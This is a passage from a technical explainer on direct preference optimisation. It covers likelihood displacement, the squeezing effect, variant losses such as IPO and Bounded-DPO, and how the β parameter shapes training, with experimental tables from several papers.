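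Prompts also share parameters, so a training step on one prompt affects the others. Razin and colleagues show that this effect is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. In one dataset of yes-or-no questions, the inner product was positive for every pair of prompts they checked. "Yes" is the chosen token for some of these questions and the rejected token for others, so lowering its probability on one question tends to lower it on the rest, including those where it is the chosen answer. Adding preference pairs can therefore make a chosen answer less likely even when the pairs do not contradict each other.

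A 200-token response involves 200 softmax distributions, one per position, but the loss depends only on the sum of the 200 log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes how a training step on one response changes the log-probability of any other. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three terms: the error signal from the loss, a measure of how similarly the two texts affect the network's parameters, and a term that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. In the paper's example of a handwritten-digit classifier, training on a 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for images of a 9. In DPO, the chosen response raises the probability of similar texts, and the rejected response lowers it. If the two responses resemble each other, the chosen response therefore also pushes the rejected one's probability up, and the rejected response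 pushes the chosen one's down.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response loses probability. If training in the earlier worked pair had halved the chosen response's probability from 0.2 to 0.1 and reduced the rejected one's from 0.4 to 0.05, the loss at β = 1 would have been 0.22, lower than the 0.29 in the original example. The total probability of all other responses would have risen from 0.4 to 0.85.

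Several groups had already noticed that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tend to fall during DPO. Razin and colleagues called the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They infer that displacement is often benign for general instructions, because DPO often improves models on them. In mathematics, almost any displacement does harm because only a few responses are correct. Several studies have found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks.

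Earlier work had attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case they could construct, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

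| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
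| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.03 for Llama-3-8B was harmless because the probability went to tokens such as "yes" without a capital, or "Yes" with a space before it, which the vocabulary lists separately. The catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, as the analysis of unembeddings predicts. Results were similar without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO in place of DPO. These experiments show that none of the earlier explanations is necessary for displacement, though some can still make it worse.

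### When training to refuse makes a model refuse less

The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and used another model to label each response as a refusal or not. When only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

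After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop cannot be a side effect of training the models to be more helpful, which often reduces refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the rejected refusal and, through the shared parameters, of similar refusals, including the chosen one. Much of the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request. Refusal rates dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

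To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues defined the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and ‖H_w‖² is the inner product of H_w with itself. A high score means that the two responses are similar from the model's point of view. If H_w is (3, 1), a rejected response with H_l = (4, 1) gives 13 − 10 = 3, and one with H_l = (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4. The formula comes from their analysis of long responses, with one simplification. The exact expression multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's probabilities, and since these coefficients were mostly positive in practice, the score sets them all to 1.

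They tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

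The score is sensitive to length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score, while a very short or empty one lowers it. The refusal experiment therefore used a length-corrected score. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals.

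Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals and increased the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but increased refusals by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. In this dataset, filtering therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the data. That is expensive when people have been paid to label the pairs, but less of a problem when a model generates and labels them.

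### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland offer a different account, which focuses on the effect of pushing down a response that was already unlikely. For a single softmax, lowering log π(y_l) by gradient descent subtracts s × (1 − π_l) from the rejected logit and adds s × π_j to every other logit j, so the most probable alternative gets the largest increase.

Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with s = 2. The probabilities become 0.941, 0.048, 0.010 and 0.0003. The first response gains 0.14, nearly all of it from the two middle responses, because the rejected response started with only 0.01. If training pushes down the first response instead, the probabilities become 0.677, 0.256, 0.055 and 0.013, so the other three all gain probability.

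Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple model that the rejected response loses probability and the most likely alternative gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few responses, as it usually is in a pretrained model, and when the rejected response is less likely.

They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or an Anthropic dataset. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and various other texts. The chosen response fell more slowly than its paraphrases, and the rejected response fell faster than its paraphrases, which fits the idea that each push spreads to similar texts. But almost every text they tracked became less likely.

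To find the missing probability, they recorded the log-probability of the model's current top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response. During DPO, the sum of these rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself by less, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore made the model much more confident in its top-ranked next tokens, whether or not these formed a good response. This may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

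Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. They prove that, in the simple model Ren and Sutherland analyse, DPO's upward push on the chosen response is enough to keep its probability from falling. This push adds s × (1 − π_w) to the chosen token's logit and subtracts s × π_j from every other logit j. Adding the downward push on the rejected token cancels all the terms in π and leaves +s on the chosen logit and −s on the rejected one, as in the single-token calculation.

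The cancellation is exact only when the two tokens compete in the same softmax. In longer responses, this holds through the first token at which the responses differ. After that, each remaining token of the rejected response has its own distribution, conditional on the rejected text before it, and the chosen response does not directly push up any probabilities there. Squeezing can then occur at those positions and spread to others through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes act on many tokens, and leave the details to later work.

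The two accounts probably describe different causes that can act together. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely under the policy, so Ren and Sutherland expect less of it when responses are sampled from the policy. In the refusal experiment, however, the policy had generated both responses, and DPO did serious damage because they were too similar. Sampling from the policy can therefore reduce squeezing but make overly similar pairs more common.

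Later work builds on the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies it to models that handle both images and text, and links squeezing to rejected responses that the model can already tell apart easily from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the weight σ(−margin) often stays too large to suppress the push on the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where the training responses change at every iteration, and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

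Ren and Sutherland also tested a remedy: including the rejected responses in the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely enough that pushing them down squeezes less. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%. The method depends on the rejected responses being reasonable answers, as many are in general preference data. Training a model to produce harmful or false answers first would be riskier, because DPO might not fully undo this.

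### Why the rejected response can dominate

The logarithm of a probability cannot rise above 0, but it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that this gives the rejected response too much influence over the loss. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 1 would add ln 2.5, or 0.92, to the gap between the log-ratios. Lowering the rejected response from 0.1 to 0.04 adds just as much, and lowering it to 0.001 adds 4.6. As the rejected probability approaches 0, the loss approaches its minimum for any fixed chosen probability above 0.

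This argument applies most directly to short responses. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −44.6 is far below the maximum of 0, so raising it could also add a lot to the gap. Cho and colleagues also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability contains a factor of 1/π(y_l | x), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But networks adjust probabilities through logits, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1.

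An imbalance still remains once the two responses have diverged. When a chosen token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.99, its derivative falls from 0.2 to 0.01. When a rejected token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.01, its derivative rises from 0.2 to 0.99. As training succeeds, the push therefore has less effect on the chosen response and more on the rejected one. Only the weight σ(−margin), which applies to both, slows the rejected response's fall.

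Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell, the rejected one's more steeply, and their combined probability declined. Few developers would repeat their data 100 times, so this run is better evidence of where the loss eventually leads than of what happens in normal training.

### Three changes to the loss

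The simplest repair adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y_w | x)

The positive number α sets the strength of the extra term. The push on the chosen response's log-probability becomes β × σ(−margin) + α, while the push on the rejected response's stays at β × σ(−margin). With the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part, β × σ(−margin), is 0.05 at the start of training, so the extra term is 20 times as strong. This ratio grows with the margin, because the DPO part shrinks while α stays constant.

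Razin and colleagues prove that the added term always pushes up the chosen response's probability. Its drawback is that it does not depend on the reference model. In the 100-pass experiment, the policy moved far from the reference model and pushed the chosen responses' probability towards 100%, a sign of overfitting. Cho and colleagues also found α hard to set. In their example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, α values of 0.01 and 0.1 barely changed DPO's behaviour, 1 worked well, and at 10 the term outweighed the comparison between the responses.

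DPO-Positive, which they credit to Pal and colleagues (2024), adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Writing r_w and r_l for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − λ × max(0, −r_w))

where λ is a positive number. If the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, r_w is not negative and the loss is the same as in DPO. If it has fallen below, the push to raise it is 1 + λ times as strong relative to the push on the rejected response.

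The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. Suppose the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.01. The DPO margin is 1.61β. With λ = 5, the penalty is 3.47β, so the expression inside σ drops to −1.86β, which gives a higher loss than at the start of training. But if the rejected response falls to about 0.0003 while the chosen one stays at 0.2, the expression returns to 1.61β. DPO-Positive's penalty also does nothing to raise the chosen response's probability once it is back at its reference level. In a small test with four prompts, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive prevented the chosen responses from falling but left one of them almost unchanged.

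Their own proposal, Bounded-DPO, limits how much a fall in the rejected response can lower the loss. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λ π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in DPO-Positive, and the rest of the loss is unchanged. At λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the gap. Any further gain has to come from raising the chosen response's probability.

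For a dataset with one pair, this guarantees that the chosen response's probability stays at or above (1 − λ) times its reference value, provided the loss never rises above its starting value. Under that condition, the margin (with the mixture in place of the rejected probability) is never negative, and the mixture is at least (1 − λ) times the rejected response's reference probability. At λ = 0.5, the chosen response's probability can fall to no less than half its reference value. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee does not cover each pair.

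Bounded-DPO loses most of the information in the rejected response, especially when the response is long. The gradient that lowers its log-probability is multiplied by the policy's share of the mixture, which starts at 0.5 when λ = 0.5. If each token of a 200-token response loses 2.5% of its probability, the response's log-probability falls by 5 and the policy's share drops below 0.01. From then on, training does little except raise the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The method also loses its link to the RLHF objective, because the log-ratio of the rejected response no longer appears in the loss.

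Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained on UltraFeedback for the IFEval comparison and on a reasoning dataset for the GSM8K comparison.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
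| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, and it beat DPO at every other value of λ tested on the smaller model, but the advantage is small. IFEval has 541 prompts, which implies a sampling error of about 2 percentage points for each score, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The order of the other methods changes from column to column. DPO-Positive beats DPO on the small model but not on the large one, and the added likelihood term helps on IFEval but not on GSM8K. Plain DPO still improved on supervised fine-tuning, which scored 23.03 on IFEval with the small model, so preventing displacement appears to add only a point or two on this kind of data. The refusal experiment, where DPO cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half, is a much stronger reason to check whether the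 chosen responses are losing probability and what is replacing them.

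## What the temperature parameter does

Researchers often call β a temperature, but it acts only during training. Sampling temperature is a separate number that divides every logit when a model generates text. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first token's probability from 0.665 to 0.867. A developer can train with β = 0.1 and then sample at any temperature.

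The shared name has some mathematical basis. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, the optimal policy is a softmax of the rewards, with β in the place of the sampling temperature.

In the DPO loss, β sets how strongly the optimal policy amplifies a preference, how far the policy can move before a preference pair contributes little to the gradient, and how large the gradient is. A small β increases the first two and reduces the third, so papers disagree about whether a small β lets the model move further from the reference model or keeps it closer.

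### How strongly the optimum amplifies a preference

Take two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Dividing the optimal policy's formula for A by its formula for B removes Z(x) and leaves

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that a judge prefers A to B, so if 60% of judges prefer A, it is 60:40, or 1.5. The optimal policy's odds are therefore the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference model's odds. The table shows the probability of A under the optimal policy when A and B are the only responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5.

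| β | 51% of judges prefer A | 60% prefer A | 75% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.998% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |

The policy reproduces the judges' split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1, a common choice, it almost never gives the response that 40% of judges preferred. In the 60% column, the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.02 at β = 1 to 0.61 at β = 0.1.

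The optimal policy also depends on the reference model's odds, but a smaller β reduces their influence relative to the judges' preferences. Suppose the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A, and 60% of judges prefer A. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of 1.5% at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) offers a second way to interpret β. Suppose the KL penalty has weight λ and judges prefer response A to response B with probability σ((r_A − r_B)/s), where a larger s means noisier judgements. Deriving DPO with this formula gives the usual loss with β = λ/s. A penalty weight of 0.1 with s = 1 therefore produces the same loss as a weight of 0.2 with s = 2. If a small β works well on some dataset, one cannot tell from that result alone whether the penalty should be weak or the labels are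 noisy.

### When the push on a pair fades

The loss depends on β only through the margin, which is β times the log-ratio gap (the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one). The weight σ(−margin) in the gradient falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, which requires a gap of 4.6 at β = 1, 46 at β = 0.1 and 92 at β = 0.05.

Whether a gap of 46 is extreme depends on the length of the responses. If both have 200 tokens, it takes only a 12% rise in the probability of each chosen token and an 11% fall in that of each rejected token. If both are single tokens, their odds have to change by a factor of about 10²⁰. Even a gap of 10 means a factor of 22,000, and at β = 0.1 the pair still has a weight of 0.27. With one-word answers and a β of 0.1, training therefore keeps updating the policy on a pair long after it almost always gives the chosen answer.

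A β from a length-normalised method also needs converting before it can be compared with a β from ordinary DPO. SimPO, the variant without a reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens before multiplying by β. If both responses have 200 tokens, a β of 2 in SimPO acts on the summed log-probabilities like a β of 0.01 in DPO. SimPO also subtracts a fixed target from the margin, so the margin must be larger before the gradient shrinks.

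### Further from the reference model or closer to it

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write that smaller values of β give softer updates and keep the policy closer to the reference model. Kruzhilov says the common view is that a smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference model. Both statements follow from the gradient, but at different points in training.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has magnitude β × σ(−margin). This starts at β/2, so a run with a tenth of the β starts with a tenth of the gradient. Later, the run with the larger β slows down because it reaches a high margin at a modest gap. In the run with the smaller β, σ(−margin) is still most of its initial value, so the gap keeps growing and eventually exceeds that of the other run.

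The pair of one-token responses from the previous section shows the crossover. If the learning rate is 1 and each logit is a separate parameter, every step adds 2β × σ(−margin) to the gap. Training repeatedly on this one pair gives the following gaps.

| Training steps | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 29 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 76 | 124 |

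After 10 steps, the policy trained with the largest β is furthest from the reference model, but after 100,000 steps the order is reversed. Whether a small β leads to a small or large departure from the reference model therefore depends on the number and size of the training steps.

### A sweep with plain gradient descent

Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The learning rate was the same for every β.

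At the first recorded step, the average gradient size was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β. The table shows part of the full sweep. For each run, it gives the KL divergence per token and the mean log-ratio gap on held-out pairs, both from the epoch (pass through the data) in which the policy best separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean log-ratio gap |
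|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

The policy moved furthest from the reference model at a β of about 0.0025 to 0.003. Runs with very small β barely moved from it, as He and colleagues' description would suggest. Above that range, a smaller β means a larger departure, as is commonly thought.

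Kruzhilov explains the shape with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β × σ(−β × gap) equal to τ and solving for the gap gives

gap = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the first step and the policy does not move. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ. Beyond that it shrinks, because 1/β falls faster than the logarithm grows.

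The observed peak implies a τ of about 0.0006. With this value the formula predicts a gap of 464 at the peak, about three times the measured mean of 152, so Kruzhilov has to scale the curve down to fit the data. The formula describes a single pair, whereas the measurements are averages over about 1,900 very different pairs. The formula predicts the curve's shape fairly well, but τ comes from the same sweep that the curve is meant to explain, so the fit shows only that the formula is consistent with the data.

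In Kruzhilov's analysis, the position of the peak depends on the learning rate. τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak to a β of roughly 0.03, other things being equal, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.2 that Kruzhilov gives as standard. A developer who used SGD with a low learning rate could therefore reduce β, expecting the policy to move further, and see it move less.

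### What an optimiser that rescales gradients changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. Both divide each parameter's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. If every gradient is ten times smaller, so is the divisor, and the step stays the same.

Writing each gradient as β × h, where h is everything except the factor β, Adam's step is

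step = −η × mean(h) / [rms(h) + ε/β]

Here η is the learning rate, mean and rms are the running average and running root mean square of h, and ε is a constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. β remains only in the term ε/β, so it has a noticeable effect only if ε/β is not much smaller than rms(h).

Kruzhilov estimated from training logs how small β has to be for this to happen. In a run with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the term would have halved the first steps at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. In a run with Mamba-2, which has a different architecture, it would have done so at β ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Both thresholds fell steeply as training went on and the gradients grew. At β = 0.1, the term shortens even the first steps by at most about 0.01% in either run.

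The AdamW experiments agree with this calculation. On UltraFeedback, runs with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, while a run with β = 0.001 learned clearly. The experiments confirm that the effect exists under AdamW, but the values that produced it are at least 100,000 times smaller than 0.1, so these runs give no reason to expect it in an ordinary run.

Further evidence comes from a rescaled version of the loss. Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant:

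rescaled loss = [−log σ(β × gap) − log 2] / β

Dividing the DPO loss by β leaves the minimum in the same place, but the gradient is then weighted by σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 for every β. Under SGD, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by β in ordinary DPO. Under Adam, it changes almost nothing at ordinary values of β, because Adam already cancels the factor. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with Adam and this loss, and the policy learned most aggressively at β = 0 and β = 0.002, and least aggressively at β = 0.015. So with Adam, or with a suitably adjusted learning rate, a smaller β lets the policy move further.

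The run with β = 0 was less stable than the others. As β approaches 0, the rescaled loss becomes −gap/2, which has no minimum, and its gradient with respect to the gap does not shrink as the gap grows. This amounts to removing the weight σ(−margin), and Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing it could make a model degenerate.

Adam cancels a factor only if it multiplies the whole gradient. In the combined loss with an added likelihood term of strength α, β multiplies the gradient of the preference term but not that of the likelihood term, so lowering β shifts the balance towards supervised fine-tuning under any optimiser. Adam also does not cancel β when its value differs between pairs in a batch.

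### Why the loss is a poor guide to choosing β

A gap of 100 at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, even though the first policy has moved twice as far, as measured by the gap.

Kruzhilov produced this situation by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD, halving the learning rate when doubling β. The table compares the two settings after six epochs, with each result averaged over four runs. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a judge model, here Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compares answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

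| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, prompts with every instruction followed | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses are practically identical, but one policy has moved three times as far from the reference model and has a win rate 14 percentage points lower. In similar pairs of runs with other models and data, the ratio of the KL divergences ranged from about 2 to 10. The losses were not always so close, differing by up to 0.03 on Anthropic's dialogue data, perhaps because its labels are noisier.

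A developer who picks the β with the lowest loss may therefore pick badly. The usual loss also tends to be lower at large β, since raising β lowers the loss for a given positive gap. The KL divergence, the gap and scores on held-out tasks are better guides. The rescaled loss separates the two runs above, because at equal margins its value is proportional to 1/β. It does not train a better model. Over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, models trained with the rescaled loss won 55.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and those trained with ordinary DPO won 54.7%, a difference well within the noise.

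### When one response always wins

The amplification table applies only when judges disagree. If every judge prefers A, the odds are infinite and remain so when raised to the power 1/β. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, whether β is 0.01 or 100. Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in response.

The objection also applies to questions whose answer is disputed. Preference datasets typically record one label for each pair, so the loss treats the chosen response as always preferred, even if 40% of judges would have preferred the other one. Classic RLHF is partly protected because a reward model trained for a single pass gives finite scores, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy follows them. In DPO, β appears only inside the margin, and at any β the loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen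 and rejected responses grows, however large it gets.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

The gap now has a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.05. If the gap exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and reduces it towards the target. When a share p of the labels favours A, minimising the average loss gives a gap of (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares this optimal gap with DPO's at β = 0.1, again for two responses with equal reference probabilities.

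| Share of labels favouring A | DPO gap | DPO probability of A | IPO gap | IPO probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 98.3% | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 75% | 11.0 | 99.998% | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 90% | 22.0 | over 99.9999% | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 100% | unlimited | 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |

IPO's optimum stays moderate even when the labels are unanimous. Its weakness is that it gives every pair with a single label the same target. A rejected response should end up 5 below the chosen one whether it is slightly clumsy or dangerous, and whether it has 3 tokens or 300. IPO also constrains only the gap between the two responses, so it does not prevent likelihood displacement.

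The two losses also differ in how β scales the gradient. In IPO, the scale factor at the start of training is 1/β, so reducing β makes the gradient larger. At β = 0.1 the factor is 10, compared with 0.05 in DPO. With plain SGD, a learning rate that suits one loss would be badly wrong for the other, so a fair comparison would have to tune the learning rate separately for each.

Label smoothing is a milder repair. Conservative DPO, which Kruzhilov credits to a 2023 note by Mitchell, treats each label as wrong with a small probability e:

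loss = −(1 − e) log σ(margin) − e log σ(−margin)

The gradient reaches zero when σ(margin) = 1 − e, where e is the assumed fraction of wrong labels. At e = 0.1, the margin is then 2.2, which is a gap of 22 at β = 0.1. The target margin is finite and the loss keeps its logistic form, but the developer has to guess e.

Azar and colleagues' objection is correct about the optimum, but it is less serious in practice because an ordinary run stops far short of that point. In the worked example with one pair, the chosen response always wins, so the gap has no upper limit, yet it reaches only 29 after 1,000 steps at β = 0.1. Once the gradient has become small, each tenfold increase in training steps adds only about 2.3/β to the gap. The HelpSteer3 sweep also ended with modest gaps at large β, and with a KL divergence of only 0.02 per token at β = 0.2.

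The drawback is that regularisation then depends on the length of training as well as on β. A β that works well for one epoch may be too small for ten. A long run can lower the probabilities of both responses, as happened in the 100-pass experiment described earlier.

### A sweep where small β did harm

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, report a case where the common temperature of 0.1 performed very badly. They studied whether a model can still learn from questions it already answers correctly every time. The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the questions were sums of three to six numbers, each with three to six digits. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions for which all eight were correct.

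The same model then compared the answers two at a time. The answer that won most often became the chosen response, and the one that won least often became the rejected response. Both were correct. After DPO, the researchers tested the model on 200 harder sums, sampling eight answers for each. Pass@1 is the average share of sampled answers that were correct, and pass@8 is the share of sums with at least one correct answer.

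| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.62% | 51.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.00% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.00% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.00% |

All five DPO runs used the same learning rate and lasted four epochs. At β = 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily with β up to the largest value tried, so the sweep does not show where it would peak. It must eventually fall, because with a large enough β the policy hardly moves and accuracy returns to the untrained model's 10.63%. Even at β = 5, DPO did slightly worse on pass@1 than fine-tuning on correct answers without any comparisons.

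The larger β made the weight σ(−margin) shrink at a smaller gap. At β = 5, the weight falls to 0.01 at a gap of 0.92, compared with a gap of 46 at β = 0.1. Because these runs used AdamW, the larger β did not simply produce larger steps.

Hiss and colleagues suggest that the preferences were too noisy to justify a larger gap. They have some evidence, since the model's rankings on these questions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of Qwen3-30B, a much stronger judge. A nearly arbitrary label still counts as a unanimous preference in the loss, and a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model to fit it.

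Another possible explanation is that the rejected responses were correct, and pushing them down lowered the probability of correct working in general. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs of refusals made refusals less likely in the same way. A larger β would limit this damage too, even with perfect labels. Repeating the sweep with Qwen3-30B as the judge would help to separate the two explanations, but Hiss and colleagues report the sweep only for self-judged pairs.

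Results on GSM8K suggest that noise in the preference pairs need not be harmful if the settings are suitable. When pairs were picked at random from correct answers, pass@1 was 67.7% after DPO, against 67.8% before training. When Qwen3-30B picked the pairs, pass@1 reached 75.5%. These results come from the best configurations in a search that included β, so they are little evidence of how DPO would have performed with a poorly chosen β.

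Hiss and colleagues note that two earlier projects, including Tülu 3, also needed β values much larger than 0.1. Such comparisons require converting β for response length. In a loss that averages log-probabilities over 200 tokens, a β of 5 acts like 0.025 in the summed loss, which is less than 0.1.

The sweep and the UltraFeedback runs, where 0.02 beat 0.01, are reasons not to assume that a small β is safer. The best value still depends on the setting. He et al. tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on four models with the same training data, and the best of the three values varied by model.

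### A separate β for each batch or pair

Using a single β assumes that every comparison is equally reliable. Several methods let β vary. For example, β-DPO (Wu et al., 2024) adjusts β during training according to the quality and difficulty of the data. A related method, α-DPO, keeps β fixed but gives each pair its own target that the margin must exceed.

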